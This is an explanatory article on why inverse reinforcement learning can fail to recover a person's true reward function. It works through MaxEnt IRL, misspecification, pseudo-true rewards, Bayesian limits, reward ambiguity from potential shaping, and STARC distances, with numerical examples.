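# Why inverse reinforcement learning may not recover a person's true reward function

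## What inverse reinforcement learning infers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers someone's goals from a record of what they do. It represents those goals as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action according to how good it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible under a given reward function. Engineers use IRL to teach robots and vehicles tasks whose goals are hard to write down, and scientists use it to model the choices of people and animals. The reward function it returns can differ from the person's true one, and in some cases no amount of further observation will correct the error.

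Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She guides the arm by hand, keeping the cup low so that a slip would do little damage. From its joint positions, the robot computes the tilt of the cup and the distances from its hand to a laptop and to the person, but it doesn't compute height above the table. Any reward function it infers will therefore be some weighted combination of tilt and those two distances, even though she cared about height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports a very similar experiment with real participants.

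### The problem in exact terms

A state describes the situation at one moment, here the pose of the arm and the position of everything on the table. An action is what the arm does next. A transition is the step from one state to the next through an action. Because a cup can slip, the same action may lead to different next states with different probabilities. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, action or transition.

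Rewards arrive over time, and the usual way to add them up uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. The total is the return:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward of the first step, R₁ of the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of what it would count for now. An optimal policy is one that takes only actions leading to the highest expected return. States, actions, transition probabilities, starting state, reward function and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds step by step.

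*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the IRL problem roughly as follows. The learner observes a policy derived from an unknown reward function R and must find a reward function as similar to R as possible, in whatever sense of "similar" matters for the purpose. In practice the learner does not see a whole policy, so *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the input as a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and the output as the reward function that best explains them.

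The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in an abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Arora and Doshi report that he had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand, and that he argued a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms, two for when the learner knows the full policy and one for the realistic case where it has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. They also found that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, and they suggested choosing the one under which the observed policy most clearly beats the alternatives.

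### Rewards built from features

A learner cannot search through every conceivable rule for scoring states, so most IRL methods restrict the search. The common restriction is to build the reward from features, which are measurable properties of a state or trajectory. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for instance, lists eight for an arm with a coffee cup: the height of the hand above the table, the tilt of the cup, and the hand's distance from a laptop, a person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The reward is then a weighted sum,

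R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights. A negative weight on height means that lower is better. To learn the reward is to learn w.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving to explain why one might want to learn these weights instead of writing them down. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently say what the weights are.

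Linearity has a useful consequence. Define the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expected return of the policy is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return for every w, even if their movements look different. To estimate the person's feature expectations, the learner adds up the discounted features along each demonstration and averages these sums over the demonstrations, which requires no knowledge of her reward.

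### How behaviour is supposed to follow from reward

Inferring a reward from feature averages also requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward produces their actions. Skalse and Abate treat three such models as standard because most of the IRL literature uses one of them.

The simplest model of a person's behavior is optimality, which assumes that they always take an action with the highest expected return. Ng and Russell used this model. It doesn't allow for the accidental mistakes that real people make.

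Boltzmann rationality makes better actions exponentially more likely without making them certain. Write Q\*(s, a) for the return the person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The model then has it that

P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′)),

with the sum running over all the available actions a′. The parameter β sets how consistently the person picks the better action. If one action is worth 1 more than another, then at β = 1 she takes it about 2.7 times as often, and at β = 3 about 20 times as often. At β = 0 she acts at random.

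Under the maximal causal entropy model, a person maximises the expected discounted sum of R + αH, where H is the entropy of her action choice in the current state (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and α sets the size of this bonus for random choices. Skalse and Abate justify the bonus with a train journey on which one route is direct and the other is slightly faster, but only if the traveller makes every connection. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but a person who knows that she makes mistakes would more likely take the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures this caution, rather than any enjoyment of randomness, because it favours plans that still work out when some of the choices along the way are random.

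The last two models turn values into probabilities through the same exponential formula, but they apply it to different values. Boltzmann rationality scores each action as though the person will act perfectly afterwards, whereas the causal entropy model takes her later randomness into account. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the difference with three equally good routes between two places. At the first junction, one road runs straight to the destination and the other later forks into two. A Boltzmann model predicts that 50% of drivers will take the direct route and 25% will take each of the others, while the entropy model predicts a third on each route. If drivers really did divide equally among the three routes, a learner using the entropy model would infer that they were indifferent, but one using the Boltzmann model would infer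 that they slightly disliked the direct road.

### The algorithm step by step

Ziebart and colleagues start from the observation that many different distributions over paths reproduce the same average features. Their rule for choosing among them is the principle of maximum entropy: take the distribution that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form. The probability of a path ζ is

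P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where f(ζ) is the total of each feature along the path (their version adds features without a discount) and Z(w) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and higher reward makes a path exponentially more likely.

The learner looks for the weights that give the recorded demonstrations the highest probability. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the weights is the person's average feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. The learner therefore lowers a feature's weight if the person collects less of that feature than the model predicts, and raises the weight if she collects more.

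To illustrate the loop, suppose the robot does measure height after all, and only two paths cross the table, a low one with a height total of 2 and a high one with a total of 5. The paths are alike in every other feature. The person takes the low path nine times out of ten, so her average height total is 2.3.

1. Start with a weight of 0 on height. The model finds both paths equally likely and expects an average of 3.5.
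2. Subtract: 2.3 − 3.5 = −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −0.12.
3. Recompute. The low path now has a probability of about 59%, the expected average falls to about 3.23, and the difference shrinks to −0.93.
4. Repeat until the difference reaches zero. That happens at a weight of about −0.73, where the model takes the low path exactly 90% of the time.

Real tasks have too many paths to list, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using two sweeps. The backward sweep starts from the possible end states and sums the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that could follow each state. These sums give the probability of each action. The forward sweep starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits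 by its features, then adding the results across states, gives the expected feature totals for the subtraction.

When outcomes are uncertain, the entropy of whole paths mixes the randomness of the person's choices with the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable and possibly risky results (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Causal entropy corrects this by measuring only the randomness of the choices, each given what the person knows at the time. The procedure is otherwise the same: compute the best policy for the current weights, take one step on the weights, and repeat until they stop changing. Gleave and Toyer first introduce the weights as penalties for failing to match each feature, and only later interpret them as a reward. Newer methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network, and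 some of them can handle simulated robots with continuous movements.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The model treated each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments as a state and described routes with 22 features covering road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing IRL method. These figures measure how well the model predicts routes, not whether the learned weights match the drivers' actual priorities. The researchers also fitted a single "collective utility function" to all 25 drivers, so the weights do not describe any individual driver.

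### Imitating a person and learning what she wants

Abbeel and Ng prove that a learner can behave as well as a person without ever finding her reward function. Suppose that the learner's policy has feature expectations μ(learner) within a distance ε of the person's, μ(person). For any reward weights w of length at most 1, the two returns differ by w · μ(learner) − w · μ(person), which cannot exceed ε in size. Since the true weights are among these w, the learner does not have to know them. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the true reward function, and that its guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations.

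When IRL is used for imitation, a wrong reward function is good enough if it produces the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate contrast this with using IRL to learn what the observed person prefers. In that case, the reward function is itself the result, so its errors matter even if it produces perfect behaviour in the original setting.

The difference matters in practice when the setting changes. If the laptop stood on a tall stand in every demonstration with the coffee cup, a low path was also far from the laptop, and a reward for distance from the laptop would reproduce the person's movements very well. But if the laptop is then laid flat on the table, a robot maximising the same reward will lift the cup high into the air, which the person was trying to avoid. Matching feature expectations kept the robot's behaviour acceptable only in the environment where the matching was done.

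Yet a learned reward is supposed to prove useful in new environments. Russell argued for IRL on the grounds that a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward behind it still applies. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make a similar separation in their plan for building AI agents that act as their users intend. They would first learn what the user wants, with demonstrations as one of several possible sources, and then train an agent to achieve it. One advantage they name is that developers can later use a more capable agent in the same setup. That agent will find behaviour the user never demonstrated, and only the learned reward function determines whether that behaviour is good.

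### What the algorithm takes for granted

The calculation above always returns some set of weights. Reading those weights as the person's true reward function requires several assumptions, which the learner makes before it sees any data:

- The features cover everything the person cares about, and her reward really is a weighted sum of them.
- The behavioural model is right. She chooses in the way the formula describes, with the discount factor and the transition probabilities that the learner has written into it.
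- The demonstrations are numerous and varied enough for their averages to stand in for her real feature expectations, and to show how she trades one feature against another.
- One person produced all the demonstrations, or several people who share a reward function, and that function stayed the same throughout.

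## What the learner converges to when its assumptions are wrong

The learner's assumptions are misspecified when no reward function available to the learner, combined with its behavioural model, would generate the person's actual behaviour. Statisticians have studied estimation under misspecification since the 1960s, and their results carry over to IRL. The estimate usually still settles on one value as data accumulates, but that value can be far from the truth.

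### Why the estimate settles on the closest fit

The algorithm in the previous section uses maximum likelihood, which means it chooses the weights that give the recorded demonstrations the highest probability. Suppose the learner's assumptions are correct and also identifying, meaning that no two of its candidate reward functions predict the same behaviour. Maximum likelihood then converges on the true reward function as the number of demonstrations grows.

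To say what takes the place of the true reward when the assumptions are wrong, one needs a measure of how badly a model fits. Let q(ζ) be the probability with which the person really produces the path ζ, and P(ζ | w) the probability that the learner's model gives that path under weights w. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's behaviour to the model is

D(w) = Σ q(ζ) log [q(ζ) / P(ζ | w)],

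with the sum running over all paths. It is the average log-ratio of the real probability to the predicted one, taken over the paths the person actually produces. It is zero if the model predicts her behaviour exactly and positive otherwise.

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the limit of maximum likelihood in a few lines:

1. The learner picks the w that maximises the average of log P(ζ | w) over its demonstrations.
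2. As demonstrations accumulate, the law of large numbers brings that average close to its expected value under the person's real behaviour, E[log P(ζ | w)].
3. That expected value equals E[log q(ζ)] − D(w).
4. The term E[log q(ζ)] does not contain w. Maximising the whole expression therefore means minimising D(w).

If some w reproduces the person's behaviour, the divergence D(w) is zero at that w, and the learner finds it. If none does, the learner converges to the w with the smallest divergence. Statisticians call that value the pseudo-true parameter, and the corresponding reward function is the pseudo-true reward. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification".

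The lecture notes describe their derivation as heuristic and cite Halbert White for the conditions that make it rigorous. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, which may differ from the quantity the researcher wanted. He also warned that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is wrong, and offered replacements.

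Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for IRL itself. They showed that, with unlimited data, the optimisation problem behind maximum causal entropy IRL has the same solution as maximum likelihood. A learned reward's shortfall from the best attainable score is, up to a constant factor, its KL divergence from the person's trajectories minus the smallest divergence that any reward in the learner's class achieves. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, even under misspecification. They measure that error from the best-fitting weights, so a hundred times as many demonstrations would bring the learner roughly ten times closer to the pseudo-true reward but would not change the gap between the pseudo-true reward and the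 true one.

### A worked example with two routes

A person often has to choose between two routes, one of which is faster. Her true reward gives a weight of +1 to the time saved, which is always one unit, and −2 to a busy road. She takes the faster route with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 for a choice between two options. The learner uses the correct formula and measures the time saved correctly, but it has no feature for traffic. Under its model, she takes the faster route with probability σ(w), where w is the weight on time saved, whether or not the road is busy.

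In half of her choices the faster route is quiet. The difference in reward is then +1, and she takes the faster route 73.1% of the time. In the other half the faster route is busy, the difference is 1 − 2 = −1, and she takes it 26.9% of the time. Overall, she takes it exactly 50% of the time. The only weight that predicts 50% is w = 0, so the learner infers that she does not care about time.

More observation makes the learner's estimate more precise but no closer to the true weight. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is about 0.2 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000. With 10,000 choices, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.04, and the true weight of +1 lies 50 standard errors away. The true weight on time also fits the record poorly when the learner's model leaves out traffic. If the person took the faster route 50 times out of 100,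 a weight of 0 makes that record about 165,000 times as probable as a weight of +1 does.

The limit also depends on where the person is observed. Suppose that in one place the faster route is busy in 10% of her choices. She takes it 68.5% of the time, and the learned weight tends to +0.78. In another place, where the faster route is busy in 90% of her choices, the weight tends to −0.78. Her reward function is the same in both places, yet a learner trained in the second would send her along the slower route at night, when both routes are empty. Combining data from the two places would not help, because the weight would then tend to another value that depends on how often the faster route is busy in the combined data.

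Traffic distorts the learned weight even when it is unrelated to which route is faster. If each route is busy half the time, independently of the other, the person takes the faster one in 67.1% of choices and the learned weight tends to +0.71. The sign is correct this time, but the learner treats the variation caused by traffic as randomness in her choices, so it underestimates how much she cares about time.

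If the record contained only the time saved and the route taken, the tests for misspecification in White's paper would find nothing wrong in this example, because the model predicts 50% and the observed frequency is 50%. In Skalse and Abate's formal account, the learner likewise converges to a reward function whose predicted behaviour matches the data, although the person's actual reward function produced that data through a different process. Only a record of the traffic would expose the mistake, by showing that the model is wrong in one direction on quiet roads and in the opposite direction on busy ones.

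Some wrong assumptions do much less damage. If the person's true β were 2 and a learner with both features assumed 1, it would double both weights and still rank every pair of routes correctly. *The Statistical Compass* makes the broader point that, in one class of statistical models, whether a wrong assumption about one component spoils the estimate of another depends on how the two enter the model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how far the learned reward can move for a given KL divergence between the assumed and the real human behaviour, and find both reassuring and alarming cases.

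Closeness in KL divergence is also not always useful. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) notes that the pseudo-true value may not be meaningful when the data contains outliers or contamination, because the divergence is very sensitive to them. If the model assigns almost no probability to an event that occurs, that event adds a very large log-ratio to the average. Suppose a person's weight on time is 5 and she faces no traffic, so she chooses the faster route 99.3% of the time. If a faulty sensor swaps the two routes in 5% of the records, the observed frequency drops to 94.4% and the learned weight to about 2.8. Collecting more records from the same sensor will not correct the error.

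### Why a Bayesian learner does no better

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of committing to a single best set of weights. Its probabilities before seeing any data are called the prior. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed behaviour under that candidate, then rescales the results to get the posterior. Keeping many candidates does not necessarily protect the learner from the mistake above.

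A Bayesian learner can't recover a reward to which its prior gives zero probability, because updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and the result is still zero. In the route example, every candidate reward ignores traffic, so the true reward (+1 for time and −2 for a busy road) has zero probability however much data the learner sees. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) showed in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that, among the candidates that the prior allows, the posterior gathers around those whose predicted distributions have the smallest KL divergence from the real one.

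A good prior on the weights the learner does have only delays convergence to the wrong answer. Suppose the learner starts almost certain of the correct weight on time, with a bell-shaped prior centred on +1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The prior counts only once, while every new choice adds to the likelihood. After 10,000 choices, half of them on the faster route, the most probable weight has fallen from the correct value of +1 to about 0.04.

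Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the shape of the posterior as well as its location. With enough data, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, but its width can be wrong. In their example, a model assumes that measurements vary around their mean with a variance of 1. If the real variance is larger, the model's intervals are too narrow, and if it is smaller, they are too wide. The usual correction, the sandwich formula, corrects the width of an interval built around the maximum likelihood estimate but not its centre. In the route example with independent choices, the width is already right, so the interval is accurate for the pseudo-true weight of 0 but useless for estimating the true weight of +1.

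Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that under a wrong model, the posterior may end up confined to a set of several values without converging to any fixed distribution over them. This happens in a version of the route example where the prior allows only two weights on time, +1 and −1, with equal probability, and the person still takes the faster route half of the time. Each fast choice raises the log-odds in favour of +1 by 1, and each slow choice lowers them by 1, so the log-odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 choices they are typically about 100 away from zero, and the learner is nearly certain of one of the two weights. If the observations continue for long enough, the log-odds will cross zero and the learner will become nearly certain of the other weight.

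### Errors that more data removes and errors that it does not

The error in a learned weight has two parts. The first is the distance between the estimate and the value it converges to, which comes from random variation in a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The second is the distance between that value and the true weight. In the route example, the missing feature contributes 1 to this second part, however many choices the learner sees.

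A standard error measures only the part of an estimate's error that is due to chance. If it is close to zero, repeating the study in the same way, with the same features and behavioural model, would give nearly the same estimate. The table sorts the main sources of error in IRL by how they change with more demonstrations of the same kind.

| Source of error | With more demonstrations of the same kind | What could reduce it |
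|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in a small sample | Shrinks, roughly with the square root of their number | More demonstrations |
| Demonstrations from too few situations | Stays | Demonstrations in new situations |
| Several reward functions that predict the same behaviour | Stays | Other environments, or evidence other than behaviour |
| A missing feature | Stays, and its size depends on where the person acted | Adding the feature |
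| A wrong behavioural model | Stays | A more accurate model of how the person decides |
| A wrong assumption about the person's options or knowledge | Stays | Evidence of what she could do and what she knew |
| Several people treated as one | Stays, with the learner settling on a compromise | A separate reward function for each person or group |
| A reward function that changes | Stays | A model that allows for the change |

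Two of these rows describe problems that can arise even when every assumption is true. A person who has only driven on motorways has shown nothing about how she feels about speed bumps, and several reward functions, including the true one, may fit her behaviour equally well. Misspecification is different because it can rule out the true reward function and still leave the learner with a clear and stable answer.

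### Mistaken actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans brought this statistical problem to IRL in an essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which considers the proposal, which they associate with Russell, that AI systems could learn human values by IRL. Their central worry is that nobody observes values directly, so training a learner only to predict recorded actions doesn't favor the right values over wrong ones that predict those actions just as well. They describe three things a learner might misjudge about a person: their available actions, their information, and their long-term plans.

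If the learner assumes that a person could have taken an action that was impossible for them, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it. Deciding what counts as an action is also difficult. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on mental processes that the video doesn't show. Using software that labels the blow as an ordinary action means assuming, without evidence, that it does.

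*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) later examined what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person has. Its introductory example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulated grid worlds, a robot that left out some of the person's real options tended to become overconfident, and one that added options she never had tended to become underconfident. The median loss of reward was zero for every type of mistake tested, because the robot's beliefs often did not shift enough to change its behaviour, but some losses were severe. In the worst cases, the person's best available choice was, under her true reward, the worst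 of the options the robot thought she had, and the robot moved towards the opposite of what she wanted.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge will infer that they wanted a walk, since someone who wanted a drink and knew about the closure would not have gone. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A learner that watches a person's key-presses may see them repeatedly reset forgotten passwords and infer that resetting passwords is the goal.

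In one small simulation of procrastination, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and the learner has to infer the reward she attaches to finishing. One version of the learner assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise. Such a person would do the task at once or never, so after six days of watching her wait, this learner is very confident that finishing is worth too little to her to justify the work. When she finally does the task, its estimate returns to roughly where it started, because it now attributes all nine days of behaviour to noise. The other version allows for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give extra weight to effort and rewards that are close at hand. It never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. The same observations therefore lead to different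 conclusions when only the behavioural model changes, though the simulation doesn't show how large such errors are among real people.

A learner can also mistake the steps of a long-term plan for what the person values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if it gets even a few details of the plan wrong, it may score below 99%, and a learner that selects for accuracy will then choose the wrong model. That model can fail when circumstances change. If the person is given a shortcut to the goal, they will take it, but the model predicts that they will carry on with the boring work.

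Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real data may be rich enough to reveal a person's plans. The way somebody studies might show that they are preparing for an exam rather than enjoying themselves, and a model that accounted for the exam would then make better predictions in many small ways. They find this reasonable but point to language modelling, where models built on the grammatical structure of sentences had failed to predict the next word better than models that ignored it. Part of the difficulty with plans comes from the records, since internet services mostly hold short snapshots of many people and may log a student's reading but not the exam. The editor who reposted the essay remarks that this part of the difficulty would disappear if the learner had the person's entire policy.

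Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment became available, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both predict his behaviour accurately across a wide range of situations, including many that never occur. Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would not find his true values even from an infinite series of random hypothetical situations, and that people decide between the two theories by drawing on what they know about addiction. They mention a proposal to rely on the choices people make after careful reflection, which may track their values more closely, but they regard turning that into a workable and safe algorithm as an unsolved problem.

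## Different rewards behind the same behaviour

A learner may be left with several reward functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well, even if all its assumptions are true and it sees the person's entire policy. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. In IRL it is usually only partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrows the candidates to a set and choosing between them requires something other than the data. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give the example of someone who moves from place A to place B, either because they like B or because they dislike A.

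The set of reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be very large. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, a reward function that may depend on the state, the action and the next state consists of 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 numbers. A policy has only 300 free numbers, three for each state, because the four action probabilities must sum to one. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore leaves most of the 40,000 numbers undetermined.

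### Changes that leave behaviour the same

In the most extreme case, the reward function is zero everywhere, and every policy is optimal because all policies earn the same return. A learner that requires only that the observed policy be optimal can therefore explain any behaviour by concluding that the person cares about nothing. The learner can avoid this by assuming, as Skalse and Abate do in their main result on optimal policies, that a person with several equally good actions takes each of them at least some of the time. Under a zero reward, she would then take every action in every state, so the learner can rule out that reward if she never takes one of the actions in some state.

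Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A person who acts optimally makes the same choices whether spilling a cup has a reward of −1 or −1,000, provided all her other rewards are scaled by the same factor. Under Boltzmann rationality the scale does affect her choices, but the learner can recover it only if β is known.

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state. The new reward is

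R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Suppose a person can stay in room A or room B, or walk between them. Her discount factor is 0.9, staying is worth 0 and each walk costs her 1, so she stays where she is. Now let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Shaping adds 0.9 · 10 − 0 = 9 to the walk from A to B and 0.9 · 0 − 10 = −10 to the walk back. The walk back comes one step later, so a round trip gains 9 − 0.9 · 10 = 0. Nor does it help to go to B and remain there. Each step spent in B now loses 1, and over an endless stay these losses exactly cancel the 9 for walking in.

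The same thing happens along any path. The potential of each state is added when the person arrives and subtracted when she leaves, and the discount makes the two amounts equal. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every plan she could make from there. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward. The person who moves from A to B could therefore have a reward of 1 for being in B and 0 for being in A, or 0 for B and −1 for A, because the two differ only by a constant.

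When actions have uncertain outcomes, a learner can also shift reward between those outcomes. Suppose the person from the first example is deciding whether to carry a cup of coffee across the kitchen, and the cup slips 10% of the time. Delivering the coffee is worth 5 to her and a spill −15, so carrying the cup has an expected reward of 0.9 · 5 − 0.1 · 15 = 3. A reward function that gives 1 for a delivery and 21 for a spill has the same expected reward, 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 21 = 3, so it predicts the same decisions. Skalse and Abate call this change S′-redistribution. It can also change the reward of an impossible transition by any amount.

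Skalse and Abate work out exactly which of these changes each standard behavioural model leaves undetermined. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, and the learner knows β, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, two reward functions predict the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. The same is true of the maximal causal entropy model. If the person is optimal, many more reward functions fit, because optimal behaviour shows which action is best but not how the others compare. Suppose coffee is worth 2 to someone, tea 1 and water 0. An optimal person always takes coffee, and would still do so if tea were worth 0 and water 1. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes coffee 67% of the time, tea 24% and water 9%, and these frequencies reveal the differences in value. Occasional mistakes of a known kind therefore make a reward easier to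 infer. If the learner must also work out what kind of mistakes the person makes, more reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Where the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity does little harm if an agent uses the learned reward in the same environment it was learned from. Skalse and Abate show that, with unlimited data from a person who really is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, every remaining candidate ranks all policies in the same order as her true reward does, so an agent can plan equally well with any of them. If the person is instead assumed to be optimal, the candidates all have the same best policies but, in all but the simplest environments, can rank the other policies differently. This matters if the agent can't carry out a best policy.

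The learned numbers can mislead someone who reads them as a description of a person's preferences. In the kitchen example, one of the reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well gives a large positive reward for spilling coffee.

Acting on the inferred reward becomes risky once the environment or the discount factor changes. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 uses the shaped reward from the two-room example, the additions of 9 and −10 no longer cancel, and they raise the value of the round trip by 9 − 0.5 · 10 = 4. After subtracting the cost of the two walks, the agent values the trip at 2.5, although its true value at this discount factor is −1.5. The agent values going to B and staying there even more, at 7, although the true value is −1. It therefore leaves room A, even though the person's true reward gives it no reason to.

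Even a small change in the discount factor can do a lot of damage, because the candidates include shaped rewards with potentials of any size. With the same potentials and a discount factor of 0.89, the round trip gains only 0.1, but a potential of 1,000 in room B would raise that gain to 10. Skalse and Abate explain more generally that shaping can move so much reward between earlier and later steps that the mismatch in discounting outweighs everything else in the reward function.

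Two reward functions can predict the same policy under one set of transition probabilities and different policies under another. One example uses a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to step right moves one column to the right and lands with equal probability in the same row, the row above or the row below. The other three directions work in the same way. One reward function might give 1 for any of the three moves to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another might give −1 for a straight step right and 2 for each diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. Both have an expected value of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they predict the same policy. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

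Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones in even one state, or the discount factor changes at all in an environment where actions matter, none of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies. In each case, some pairs of candidates are as far apart in the new environment as two reward functions can be. These are worst-case results that place no restrictions on the reward function. They show that harmful candidates exist, but not that a learner is likely to choose one.

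A learner restricted to rewards that depend only on the current state and action avoids the ambiguity from redistribution alone. It can't avoid the ambiguity from combining redistribution with potential shaping, which adds γ times the expected potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one. The learner computes that expectation with the old transition probabilities, so the added amounts no longer cancel when the probabilities change.

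### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Measuring how wrong a learned reward is requires a distance between reward functions that ignores harmless differences. Hong and colleagues, in the study of misspecification mentioned earlier, used Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Skalse and Abate (2024) object in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this distance can be too large or too small. It places a reward function far from a large multiple of itself, although both rank all policies identically. It also places a very small reward function close to its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

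Skalse and Abate use a different family of distances, the STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison). Their standard version has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one by potential shaping and redistribution, take the smallest in Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward function and halve the Euclidean distance between the two results.

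For a single choice between three drinks, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. Rewards of 2 for coffee, 1 for tea and 0 for water become 1, 0 and −1. Dividing these by their length gives about 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 give the same result, so their STARC distance from the original rewards is 0, while their Euclidean distance is about 20. Swapping the original rewards for tea and water gives a STARC distance of 0.5 but a Euclidean distance of only 1.4. Reversing the whole order gives a STARC distance of 1, the maximum.

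What makes STARC distances useful is their relation to regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward. Let J(π) be the true expected return of policy π, and let d be the distance between the true and learned rewards. Suppose an agent switches from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under the learned reward. Skalse and Abate prove that

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d,

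where max J and min J are the best and worst returns any policy can earn, and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound. For another constant L, there is always some switch of this kind that loses at least L · (max J − min J) · d. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for the worst-case regret to be small. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

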